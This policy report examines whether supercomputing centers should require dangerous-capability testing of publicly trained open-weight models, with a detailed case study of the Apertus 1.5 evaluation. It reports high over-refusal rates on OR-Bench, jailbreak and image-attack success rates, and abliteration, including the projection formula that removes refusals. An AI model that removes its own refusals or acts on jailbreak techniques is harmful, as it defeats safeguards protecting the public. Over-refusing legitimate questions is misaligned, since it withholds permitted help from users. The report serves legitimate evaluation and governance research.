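Training Apertus 1.5 70B took about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 71 percent of the threshold. Each additional trillion tokens would add about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model would cross the threshold after roughly 7 trillion more. The developers' more detailed count for the first version is slightly higher per token, and at that rate a little over 5 trillion more would be enough.

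This assumes that compute from successive rounds of training adds up, which it does under the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines treat everything the original provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. Calling the next version a new model would not reset the count, because a provider that starts from existing weights must also count the compute used to train them.

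The 7.1 × 10^24 figure leaves out fine-tuning, which also counts. The provider must also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30 percent. Even if the true figure for Apertus were 30 percent higher, the model would still be just below 10^25. Under the guidelines, providers in this position are to keep monitoring their compute.

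A center could not work out from its own records how much computation counts toward the legal threshold. The Apertus 1.5 project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, which could deliver about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 percent of peak speed. Adding that to the computation used to train the first version would put the model far over the threshold. But much of the allocated time doesn't count, so the center would need the developer's figures.

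The rule is much looser when a different group continues the training. That group usually becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The extra 2 trillion tokens for Apertus 1.5 took about 13 percent of the original run's compute, so an outside group doing the same work would probably have had no duties as a provider. For an original model above 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the compute of the first Apertus run. An academic group could therefore take a powerful commercial open-weight model, train it further on a public machine and release the result without any duty to test it under the Act.

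### What the Commission can enforce

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that this year's Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The enforcement date for general-purpose models stayed the same.

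The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For an open-weight model, a demand for information before release would be more useful than a recall.

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office expects to continue and intensify technical discussions with companies, and to use formal powers when those discussions are insufficient. Models on the market before August 2025, such as BLOOM and Poro, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Apertus 70B came out a month too late for that grace period. The Commission cannot use these powers to require systemic-risk evaluations from a provider whose model is outside the systemic-risk category.

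### The United States

American state laws set an even higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 14 times the estimate for Apertus 1.5. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These companies must publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. The law does not prescribe a standard set of tests. It also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster whose access terms could include a testing condition from the start.

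New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. A university model of today's size would be well below the threshold anyway.

Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue threshold of 500 million dollars. It very likely would not require testing of today's academic models either, because it targets developers of frontier models. The revenue threshold alone would not reliably exempt universities, since the largest have budgets in the billions. No general federal law requires such tests, so a university using NAIRR time would not have to run them before release unless a contract or grant required them.

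### Switzerland and Japan

Switzerland has no general AI law. In February 2025 the Federal Council, the country's government, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to make any further changes mostly sector by sector. Swiss law therefore does not require the Apertus team to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act can still apply, because it covers providers based anywhere who place a model on the EU market. If the team trained a future Apertus model with more than 10^25 FLOP and released it in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission and evaluate the model.

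Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly meant to encourage AI research and use. It lets the government investigate cases of harm and give guidance, but it sets no fines for developers and no compute threshold above which they must test their models. The government's guidelines for AI businesses are voluntary. Even a group that trained a much larger successor to Fugaku-LLM would have no duty under this law to test it before release.

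## How BLOOM, Fugaku-LLM and the LUMI models were tested and released

The teams that built BLOOM, Fugaku-LLM and the models trained on LUMI appear to have decided for themselves what to test and when to publish. Most of the tests they reported measure language skills, and a few look for bias, toxicity or unsafe answers. BLOOM has the most detailed public record, but its technical report includes no test of whether the model could help someone with weapons or cyberattacks. The team could have run such a test and left the results out of the report.

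| Release | Public support | Main evaluations reported | Terms for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Grant of time on Jean Zay | Language tasks, code, bias and toxicity | 13 restrictions on use |
| Fugaku-LLM, 2024 | Time on Fugaku under a government policy | Conversation in Japanese | Its own terms, with commercial use allowed |
| Poro 34B, 2024 | Time on LUMI | Finnish, English, translation and code | Apache 2.0 |
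| TildeOpen, by March 2026 | Time on LUMI | Comparison with other multilingual models | CC-BY-4.0, which requires attribution |
| LLM-jp-4, April 2026 | Project led by a public research institute | Conversation and answers to sensitive questions | Open-source license |

### The Jean Zay grant

According to a history by BigScience, BLOOM began in early 2021, when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, discussed the idea with the people in charge of the Jean Zay supercomputer, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. That February, Hugging Face staff and French researchers applied for 5 million hours on the machine.

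BLOOM's final training run took much less than the 5 million hours in the application. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the run used 384 GPUs for about three and a half months, or 1,082,990 compute hours. GENCI's announcement, *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022), puts the training at the equivalent of 5 million hours, probably because GENCI was counting the whole grant.

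Trial runs and evaluation used much of the remaining time. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run produced about 37 percent of the emissions from the project's computing on Jean Zay. If emissions were roughly proportional to hours, the project used about 2.9 million hours in total. Evaluation was already a normal use of the allocation, so GENCI could have asked for more evaluation without finding the team another machine.

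GENCI mentioned no conditions on the grant in its announcement, although the agreement itself may have contained some. It presented the model's openness as the main achievement and added that the license prohibits malicious uses. The BLOOM paper lists Requena of GENCI and Lavallée of IDRIS among its engineering contributors, so people at both organizations could have raised the question of testing long before the release.

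### BigScience's charter and license

More than 1,200 people eventually registered with BigScience, which divided the work among 30 working groups. To guide them, BigScience wrote an ethical charter whose values included openness, reproducibility and responsibility. It promised to release the model openly, "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model".

The charter did not explain how to take those risks into account. It required no particular test, set no level of risk at which members would withhold the model, and gave no committee the job of deciding whether to release it. BigScience aimed for consensus, and any member could object. The charter acknowledged that predicting every use of a model is difficult, and left the details to the license and the model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limits.

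The members who worked on the license first considered banning commercial use. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains that they found commercial use hard to define and often less relevant to the risk of harm than other aspects of how a model is used. They instead wrote a license that prohibits specific uses, drawing on the model card, participants' views and the draft EU AI Act.

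BLOOM's license, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022), has 13 restrictions. They forbid using BLOOM for harassment, impersonation, harmful disinformation, discrimination, medical advice or predicting crimes, among other things. None mentions weapons or cyberattacks, but the first forbids any illegal use, which would cover most attacks.

BLOOM's license requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass the restrictions on to its users. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot do this with weights that people have already downloaded. The license might deter a company that worries about lawsuits, but probably not someone already planning a serious crime.

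### What BigScience tested

Jernite and colleagues published BLOOM's release plan two weeks before the model came out. It divided the evaluations into three groups, covering how the model represents language internally, how well it performs tasks such as summarization, and what social biases it shows, but none tested for dangerous capabilities.

BigScience planned to make BLOOM's weights widely available once training ended, while it was still building its evaluation suite. The license is dated 19 May 2022, when the model was still in training. BigScience had therefore decided on an open release before it could test the finished model. It could still use the evaluations to improve the model card and warn users about problems, but it had not named any result that would stop the release.

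The team tested BLOOM for bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the social group they mention, and one expresses a stereotype. They prompted BLOOM to choose the more likely or realistic sentence. It scored 49.8 percent in English and 50.6 percent in French, where 50 percent means no overall preference for stereotypes.

Le Scao and colleagues read this as a sign of limited bias but warn that the test covers only some situations and languages. It covered two of the 46 human languages BLOOM was trained on. A model that did not understand the question would also score about 50 percent. That may have happened here, because BLOOM's average score was close to chance on several ordinary language tasks in the same paper. Tests for dangerous capabilities can have the same problem, since a low score may mean that the testers prompted the model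 badly.

On HELM, an outside benchmark that compared many language models, BLOOM was slightly more toxic than average in English, about average for bias and among the best for fairness. The HELM paper appeared in November 2022, four months after BLOOM, so its results don't show what the team knew at release.

The closest thing to a cyber test was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. BLOOM solved about 16 percent of them with one attempt each and 55 percent with 100 attempts. The strongest version of Codex in the comparison, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 29 and 72 percent. BLOOM was probably too weak at programming to be of much use to a skilled attacker, but HumanEval did not measure its ability to find security flaws or its knowledge of biology or chemistry.

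BigScience did its work before AI companies commonly tested for dangerous capabilities, so judging the project by today's standards would be unfair. Its members also had a serious argument for early release, which was that outsiders should be able to study the model and find problems its developers had missed. Outside study works well for finding bias, because speakers of a language are often the best judges of how a model treats them. But it is a poor safeguard against a capability that could help cause mass harm, because other people already have the weights by the time an outsider finds it.

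### Fugaku-LLM

Tokyo Tech, Tohoku University, Fujitsu and RIKEN started Fugaku-LLM. Fujitsu (2023) announced that the four partners would develop ways to train language models on Fugaku, under the government's policy for using the machine. Nagoya University and two companies, CyberAgent and Kotoba Technologies, joined later. RIKEN runs Fugaku and supplied one of the project's leaders, so the center was also one of the model's developers, as CSCS is for Apertus.

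Much of the work was adapting standard training software to Fugaku's processors. Tokyo Tech (2024) reported that this made the calculations six times faster and communication between processors three times faster. The research goal was largely to show that Fugaku could train such a model in a reasonable time.

The announcement described the model as transparent and safe because the team had trained it on Japanese text that CyberAgent collected itself, along with English and other data. Knowing where the data came from could help a developer remove dangerous technical material, but it is not a test of what the finished model can do.

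Fugaku-LLM's main published score was on Japanese MT-Bench, which measures how well a model handles a conversation over several turns. It scored highest among open models that Japanese developers had trained on their own data, and did especially well on questions about the humanities and social sciences. It is unclear whether the partners tested whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Training it took about one-thirteenth as much computing as training BLOOM, so such a test would probably have found little.

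The Fugaku-LLM partners put the model's weights on Hugging Face and its code on GitHub, and announced the release together. The license allows research and commercial use as long as users follow its terms. RIKEN was one of the partners, so it had a say in the release as a developer, whether or not it also had one as the machine's operator.

### Poro, Viking and OLMo on LUMI

On LUMI, the Finnish company Silo AI and researchers at the University of Turku trained Poro, a model for Finnish, English and code. As with BLOOM, open release was a goal of the project before the team had test results. The team intended to publish everything, and *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) lists the model weights, training settings, training and evaluation data, and scripts.

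Publishing the data makes later testing easier. A safety researcher can search Poro's training text for material on pathogens or explosives, which would be impossible if the developer had released only the weights. The researcher can also repeat the original evaluations. But these advantages only help people study a model that is already public.

Poro 34B is a base model, so its developers had trained it to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or decline requests. Testing whether it refuses harmful questions would therefore reveal little. A tester would need to find out whether it contains knowledge that would help someone cause harm, which often requires training the model further or including carefully written examples in the prompt.

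The same developers then trained Viking, a family of models for the Nordic languages with up to 33 billion parameters, and released it under the same license. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, also used LUMI for its first OLMo model, which has 7 billion parameters. It trained the model twice, once on LUMI's AMD chips and once on a separate cluster of Nvidia chips, and the two versions performed about equally well. If LUMI had made testing a condition of use, the condition would have applied only to the version trained there.

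TildeOpen, a more recent LUMI model from the Latvian language technology company Tilde, is a 30-billion-parameter base model that covers 34 European languages (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). Training alternated between weighting languages equally and using them in their natural proportions, to keep the model from performing worse in smaller languages.

LUMI promotes TildeOpen as "trustworthy by design" and in line with the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, but this does not mean that Tilde tested the model for dangerous capabilities. A developer can generally follow the Act without such tests if training used less than 10^25 FLOP. A model of TildeOpen's size, 30 billion parameters, would need about 56 trillion tokens of training to reach that level, several times more than any model in the earlier table.

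### The NAIRR pilot

The NAIRR pilot does not appear to have produced a large language model comparable to BLOOM or Poro. It mostly supports many smaller research projects, and a group training a very large model would need an unusually big share of the contributed computing.

Ai2 is a founding partner of the NAIRR pilot, alongside companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. NSF and Nvidia also directly support its work to build open models trained on scientific data and literature. NSF expects these models to speed up research in fields including biology and materials science. They are better candidates for dangerous capability testing than a translation model of the same size, because knowledge that helps a biologist can sometimes help someone make a weapon. NSF could require testing as a condition of an award like this, even though the work is not part of a NAIRR allocation.

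### The newer European projects

Silo AI, which the chipmaker AMD has since bought, now co-leads OpenEuroLLM with Charles University. The consortium has 20 members, including some of the EuroHPC centers (OpenEuroLLM, 2026). These centers again have people inside the project, as with BLOOM and Fugaku-LLM, so they would not have to rely on a final report to learn what a model can do or how the team tested it.

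The project also has far more computing time than the earlier ones. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced more than 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, and described itself as the first AI project with strategic access across several EuroHPC centers. Ten million hours would deliver about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on chips as fast as those in Alps, running at 30 percent of peak speed. The actual total will be lower because the chips in LUMI and Leonardo are slower, and the consortium will divide the time among many models.

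In its first year, the consortium trained a series of 2-billion-parameter models to find the best proportion of each language in the training data, according to Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM*. It then planned a model with 8 billion parameters, and this year it released Prelude, which has 9 billion. The team could also use small trial models like these to prepare safety tests with little compute before a larger run. It is unclear whether the consortium tested Prelude for dangerous capabilities.

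According to *EuroLLM-22B*, the EuroLLM team's latest release includes base and chat versions of the model, improved versions of an earlier model with 9 billion parameters, two datasets and the code to reproduce every evaluation. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found the required information in the model card but no separate datasheet, a document that describes how a developer built a dataset.

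Developers usually teach a model to decline harmful requests in the last stage of training, after the base version is complete. If they publish both the base and chat versions, someone with bad intentions can start from the base version. Safety tests on the chat version would therefore be useful for ordinary users but much less useful for judging what a determined person could do.

According to the University of Edinburgh, the EuroLLM team has a EuroHPC grant of 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, starting this year, and plans to add speech, images and video to its next models. At 30 percent of peak speed, the grant could deliver about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the estimate for EuroLLM-22B but only a fifth of the AI Act's threshold.

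### Japan's LLM-jp

Of the projects considered here, Japan's LLM-jp has the clearest public record of organized safety work. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo, runs the project, which had more than 2,600 participants by March 2026. It began with three working groups, on collecting text, building models, and fine-tuning and evaluation. *LLM-jp* (2024) reports that the project later added others, including one on safety.

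The group has tested its chat models and also tried to make them safer. For the previous generation, it published two sets of instruction-tuned models, Instruct2 and then Instruct3. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3* reports that Instruct3 was much safer than Instruct2 and almost as useful. The largest model in that generation had 172 billion parameters and its own license, while those with up to 13 billion parameters used Apache 2.0.

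In April 2026, NII released two LLM-jp-4 models, one with about 8.6 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion. JST's *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus* (2026) reports 12 trillion tokens of training text, so the smaller model would have taken roughly 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than BLOOM.

The safety score for these models comes from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese set of sensitive questions. According to LLM-jp's model card, the team used 336 of the questions and had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judge the answers. This is a more direct safety test than the bias score for BLOOM, and a team can run it quickly after every round of training. But it measures only how a model responds, so a model could score well by declining a question about explosives that it was able to answer. LLM-jp also publishes base versions that it has not trained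 to decline such questions.

LLM-jp asks users of its models to follow a government guideline on AI from December 2025, at their own responsibility. Like BigScience, it publishes the weights and relies on users to behave well, but it makes only a general request, while BigScience wrote specific prohibitions into a contract.

NII plans to release a much larger model, with 332 billion parameters, 31 billion of them active, during the Japanese fiscal year that ends in March 2027. If the team trained it on the same 12 trillion tokens, training would require about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the estimate for Apertus 70B.

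Better tests may be ready by then. AIST (2025), a national research institute for industrial technology, published slides setting out a plan for Japanese developers to build shared safety benchmarks. The draft has eight categories, including jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training), security and AI agents. Weapons have no category of their own, but the general safety category covers misuse for illegal or unethical acts, which could include them.

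The organizers planned to publish the training material but keep the test questions secret on a shared platform, so that nobody could improve a score by training on the answers. NII's safety group was to pay for the first year, and Japan's AI Safety Institute was to take over from fiscal 2026. Participants work unpaid, which keeps costs down but could make the tests hard to maintain as models improve. If the platform works as planned, a center could name the platform's tests in its access terms and receive results from a body that had not built the model.

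## How Apertus was tested before release

Apertus has the most detailed public record of dangerous capability testing of any model trained on a public supercomputer so far. Before releasing version 1.5 in July 2026, the team altered copies of the models so they would no longer decline harmful requests, then tested those copies. It also gave three outside organizations early access and reviewed the findings before deciding whether to publish. The law did not require these tests, and the developers don't mention any such requirement from CSCS.

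### The first release

Before releasing version 1.0 in September 2025, the team had tested it more simply. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tried both chat models by hand on five topics: weapons, dual-use knowledge, medical disinformation, claims about private people, and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing that justified a delay.

The Apertus developers ran these tests on the released chat models, which they had trained to follow the project's principles. If they tested only those versions, a harmless answer could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it had learned not to share it. The difference matters much more for an open-weight model, whose users can remove the refusals, than for a chatbot that stays on a company's servers.

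Hernández-Cano and colleagues published example prompts in nine classes of risk based on the Apertus charter, the document that sets out how the models should behave. Some were requests for help breaking into a company's network or planning an attack on a public place. For version 1.5, the team kept its detailed test criteria secret because they could help people with bad intentions.

### Training the models to refuse

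The team worked on the safety of version 1.5 in three stages, starting with how the models respond to ordinary users. It first trained the models to chat using 3.7 million example conversations, of which only about 16,000, or less than half a percent, showed the model declining an unsafe request. The models learned most of their caution later, when the team trained them to prefer better answers to worse ones.

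Xu and colleagues measured the effect of that later training with the hardest part of OR-Bench, a set of prompts that resemble harmful requests but are mostly innocent. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6 percent of them after the first step and 81.5 percent by the end. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so not every refusal is an error, but the finished models clearly refuse many legitimate questions.

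The team also publishes the versions from before the later training, under the same license and download conditions. Testing only the finished chat model would therefore have missed an easier route to misuse, as with EuroLLM-22B.

### Benchmark results

In the second stage, the team ran standard tests on its release candidates, the finished versions it was considering for publication. Two of these tests, WMDP and HarmBench, are the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each question has four answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. The team used HarmBench's direct requests and its human-written jailbreaks.

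| Model | WMDP, correct answers (%) | HarmBench, successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 51.4 | 35.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 53.5 | 26.5 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 54.9 | 31.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 56.7 | 29.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.8 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 45.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The larger Apertus model scores almost as high on WMDP as Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that people could already download. This supports the view that releasing Apertus added little to the hazardous knowledge available in open models. But it also means that a publicly funded team nearly matched a large company's model on this measure, so a supercomputing center could not assume that academic models contain much less hazardous knowledge than commercial ones.

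The 8B Apertus 1.5 model scored only 3.2 points lower than the 70B model, though training it took roughly an eighth of the estimated compute. It was trained on 19 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A testing condition that applied only above 10^24 FLOP, for example, would have covered the 70B model but not the 8B model.

However, small differences in WMDP scores call for some caution. Qwen3.5 9B has the lowest score in the table, although it did better than the 8B Apertus model at using software tools and handling long documents. The team scored WMDP by the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, and this format may suit some models better than others.

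The HarmBench results show that users can easily get around the models' refusals. The 8B model complied with 1.3 percent of direct requests but 31.5 percent of jailbreaks. Other developers have done better. A preview of EuroLLM-22B, also trained on a public machine, had an overall compliance rate of 8 percent when Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested it. The two Apertus reports give almost the same figure for Llama 3.3, so their results are probably comparable.

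Version 1.5 was the first Apertus release to accept images, which gave users another way to get around the model's refusals. In a test that pairs harmful requests with pictures, attacks succeeded 38 percent of the time on the 8B model and 28.5 percent on the 70B. Xu and colleagues list four comparable open models, three of which did better than the 8B model. They conclude that the main defense against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability, rather than its training to refuse.

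### Why the team tested refusal-removed versions

If a model's limited ability is the main defense, evaluators need to measure that ability separately from refusals. The team therefore used abliteration, a technique Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, to remove refusals from a copy of each release candidate.

The technique relies on a regularity in how chat models work. As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The average vector for harmful prompts differs from the average for harmless ones, and the difference between the two gives a direction associated with refusing. If r is a vector of length one in that direction and x is any of the model's internal vectors, the technique replaces x with

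x′ = x − (r · x) r

The term r · x measures how far x points in the refusal direction, and the subtraction removes that part. Someone altering the model can build the same change into its weights, so that it applies to every prompt. This takes far less computing than training a model and requires no collection of harmful examples to train on.

The team's own benchmark results show that this step was necessary because the later training changed which requests the models answered but left their hazardous knowledge intact. The 8B model's refusal rate on OR-Bench rose by 78 points during that training, while its score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, went from 51.7 to 53.4 percent. The 70B model's WMDP score also rose slightly.

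A version of Apertus with its refusals removed may still be less capable than what an attacker could build. Removing refusals, known as abliteration, doesn't teach the model anything new, whereas a determined group could train it further on specialist texts. Abliteration does at least keep testers from mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge, but how well any such test predicts real harm is a broader question.

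### The manual evaluation

The third stage, a manual evaluation of every release candidate, could block publication. The testers used English, German, French, Italian, and Serbian in Cyrillic script. They included Serbian because the models had been trained on relatively little of it and many people in Switzerland speak it. For scenarios with a malicious user, they tested both the ordinary versions and versions with refusals removed. With the ordinary versions, they posed as someone with an innocent interest and pursued the subject over several conversations.

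For weapons, Xu and colleagues imagined a moderately skilled attacker who asks the model how to make a chemical, radiological or explosive weapon at home. The versions of Apertus with refusals removed produced recipes that looked realistic. But according to Xu and colleagues, none contained enough information to make the weapon at home from the recipe alone, and none added anything to what is available on the web.

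The testers compared Apertus's answers with the results of a quick web search to try to judge uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the resources they already have. They did not measure whether people using Apertus got further than people without it. A model can also help in ways that a single recipe does not show, for instance by explaining why an attempt failed.

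The table summarizes the other areas that the team tested by hand, apart from cyberattacks.

| Area | What the testers tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Military and dual-use knowledge | Requests for knowledge that could help in an attack on civilians | Nothing useful, even with refusals removed |
| Propaganda | Fake biographies, posts and short articles in less common languages | No text that escaped common free AI detectors |
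| Sexual abuse, including of children | Requests based on Swiss Supreme Court cases | Fewer harmful answers than version 1.0; refusal-removed versions no more compliant than similar ones already available |
| Hidden instructions | Commands concealed in images, such as white text on white | The models did not follow them |
| Disinformation | Known false stories and questions about disputed territories | Very little repetition or bias |
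| Health | Questions that took a harmful claim for granted | Warnings to the user, except in Serbian |
| Private people | Invented lawsuits and requests for biographies | Mostly refusals or disclaimers, with weaker results in Serbian |

Serbian was also the language in which the models refused weapons requests less often. The team trained Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages, so its caution is probably weak in many others. This is a problem for ordinary users who ask about their health. It matters less for weapons, because an attacker can remove the refusals and ask in English.

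The propaganda result is less reassuring than it looks because the test showed only that software could recognize the text, not that the text would fail to persuade people. Free detectors make mistakes, and most people who read a post on social media never run it through one.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their testing. They compared their work with two published lists of AI risks and marked several items as only partly covered. They did not finish a planned test of how people relate to the model. They also withheld their manual results on suicide and self-harm because they could not be sure the tests measured what they were meant to.

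### What the outside evaluators found

The team gave three organizations early access to the release candidates and to versions with refusals removed. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested whether the models could help with cyberattacks. The Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, part of the Swiss defense ministry, was to assess the overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, the government's center for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, was to examine the models' ability to help with weapons.

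Xu and colleagues attribute results by name to only one of the three, Orange Cyberdefense. It found the models of limited use to an attacker and much less useful than other common open-weight models. They were also too unreliable at producing the fixed-format output that software needs to run an attack automatically.

The first finding is reassuring, but the formatting problem might not last. The 70B model already scores 70.1 at issuing single commands to software tools, close to Llama 3.3's 71.6. The team did not train this version for long tasks with tools or test it on tasks that take several rounds of tool use. Another group could add that training after release. A developer could also add it in the next version, and the cyber tests would then need repeating.

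There is much less information about the two government bodies. Xu and colleagues say in one line that the Cyber-Defence Campus took part in the cyber evaluation, and that the project's security team judged none of the reported findings to increase risk. They don't say what the findings were or give the results of the broader risk assessment. They mention only Spiez Laboratory's early access, so it is unclear whether the laboratory completed an evaluation or what it concluded.

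This gap is important because the team's own weapons test left out the making of biological and nuclear weapons. The team reasoned that biological weapons need specialized equipment and that the parts for nuclear weapons are very hard to obtain and assemble. It argues that such tests are important for the most advanced models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized model like Apertus.

This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for biological weapons, because some people who might misuse a model already work in a laboratory with the right equipment. They might lack expertise, which a language model can supply. WMDP includes questions about biology, but a multiple-choice score doesn't show whether a model could guide someone through a procedure. Spiez Laboratory has the expertise to check this, and its findings would be more informative than anything the team has published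 on the subject.

A month before the release, about 50 other outside engineers and experts from 15 organizations began checking whether the models were ready for practical use. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that the 70B model sometimes issued a command to a software tool and then invented the tool's reply. OnPrem.ai traced the problem to a faulty setting and confirmed that it was fixed in the release candidate. The problem had little to do with dangerous capabilities, but the episode shows that the project could share unreleased weights with outsiders and act on a serious finding before release.

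### How the team decided to release

The full results of the manual evaluation came with a recommendation from the project's safety and security lead on whether to release Apertus. In principle, a single risk that was both likely and severe could have stopped the release. Xu and colleagues do not say who made the final decision, but they describe the judgments on individual findings as the project's own, including that Orange Cyberdefense's results were not serious enough to block publication.

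For several risks, the team compared Apertus with models that people could already download. The team accepted its weak results on health advice and private individuals partly because it did better than other common open-weight models. This comparison is a sensible way to estimate what one more release would change, since someone who wants a less safe model can easily find one.

When many developers rely on the same reasoning, each new release raises the level of risk that the next team can call normal, even if nobody decided that this level was acceptable. The reasoning also gives no guidance to the first team whose model goes beyond what is already available. A center writing a testing condition would have to decide whether to adopt this relative standard or name capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of what other developers have done.

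Outsiders could not check the benchmark results when the models came out. On its page for the smaller model, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, Swiss AI named safety benchmarks without giving scores and said a technical report would follow within weeks. That report includes a measurement from 16 September 2026, so outsiders could not have read it until more than seven weeks after the weights became public. The full report on the manual evaluation is available only on request.

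Keeping the detailed weapons tests private is reasonable, but readers then have to trust the summary. They can't tell how many questions the testers asked, how skilled the testers were, or how close the worst answer came to being useful. A center could ask to see the full report in confidence, which would let it check the summary without making the questions public.

### What the supercomputing center contributed

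CSCS contributed a great deal to Apertus 1.5, but little of it concerned safety testing. The project's list of contributors includes 15 people from CSCS under infrastructure, but none of the 11 people under evaluations and safety is from CSCS. Two senior people from CSCS also served as advisors, so the center had input into the project, but there is no sign that it reviewed the test results in its role as the operator of Alps.

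The center's engineers mostly made the training faster and more reliable. They tuned the machine's network, storage and memory for the project and supplied a tool that checks each group of processors before a job starts. When training slowed to about a tenth of its normal speed after a restart, they traced the fault to a limit in the network software.

CSCS also supported the work with a grant. Of the project's 9 million GPU-hours, the logged main training runs used about 225,000 for the 8B model and 1.5 million for the 70B. Evaluation used part of the rest, but the team does not say how much.

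Testing by hand probably needed very little of the computing allocation. Swiss AI's instructions for running the 70B model use four GPUs. Keeping one copy running for testers around the clock for 30 days would take 2,880 GPU-hours, or about 0.03 percent of the allocation. Several copies and a full set of benchmarks would take more, but computing time was very unlikely to be the obstacle, and skilled testers are much harder to find.

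Security staff at CSCS became involved when the project threatened the center's network. To teach the models about images, the team had to download huge numbers of pictures from across the web, and a few of the addresses were on security blacklists. The requests set off alarms at the center. After repeated attempts to reach blocked sites, internet providers blacklisted an address shared by the center's users, which could have cut off unrelated research projects.

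Data collection stopped while the developers and the center's network and security teams built a better filter. The new filter checked every download against fresh lists of dangerous sites. In its first full run, it rejected fewer than one in 10,000 downloads, so the project lost almost no data.

This pause protected the network and was unrelated to the model's capabilities, but it is still useful evidence of how a center and a developer can work together. A large, prestigious project stopped part of its work because of a risk to other people, and the two sides solved the problem without ending the project. The center could see this problem on its own systems, but it would not detect a dangerous capability that way, because network traffic and processor use don't show what a model has learned.

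### What the case shows about a testing requirement

Apertus shows that a publicly funded team can test a large open-weight model for dangerous capabilities and still release it. The team made versions of the model with its refusals removed, tested them in several languages, shared them with outside experts and held a review that could have stopped publication. A team doesn't need to be a large company to take these steps, so a supercomputing center could realistically ask for them.

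Other academic teams might find such tests harder to carry out. The Apertus team could turn to two specialist Swiss government bodies, Spiez Laboratory and the Cyber-Defence Campus. It also had 11 people working on evaluation and safety, though their work included ordinary performance tests. A small group training a translation model may have nobody who can judge an answer about nerve agents, and it is unclear whether either Swiss body would test models for developers in other countries.

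The Apertus case is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a center made testing compulsory. The Apertus team wanted to test its models, and it had good reason to test them properly because it presents Apertus as trustworthy public infrastructure. It also chose the threats, selected the evaluators and judged the results. A team that tested only to satisfy a center could choose an easy set of threats, leave the model's refusals in place during testing and report that it had found nothing. The center would need to specify the tests in some detail to prevent this.

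The case also does not show whether the developers would hold back a model after a bad result, because Xu and colleagues describe no release candidate that the safety review blocked. The developers could have been under considerable pressure to publish. Public AI offered the new models through its own service on the day of the release (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026), and CSCS launched a service for Swiss researchers. If the safety lead had recommended against release, the project would have had to disappoint both partners.

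Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years". If the developers make it better at using tools over long tasks, the finding that Apertus 1.5 was too unreliable to automate cyberattacks may not apply to it. The published account of version 1.5 does not commit them to repeating all of the tests, though they could choose to.

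## What testing can show and what it would cost

Testing can show fairly well whether an academic model is more dangerous than the open-weight models people can already download. It is much worse at showing whether someone could do real harm with the model, because that also depends on the person's skill and equipment. For a project the size of Apertus 1.5, most of the tests would fit within 1 percent of its computing allocation. Finding experts to write the questions and judge the answers would be harder than finding the computing time.

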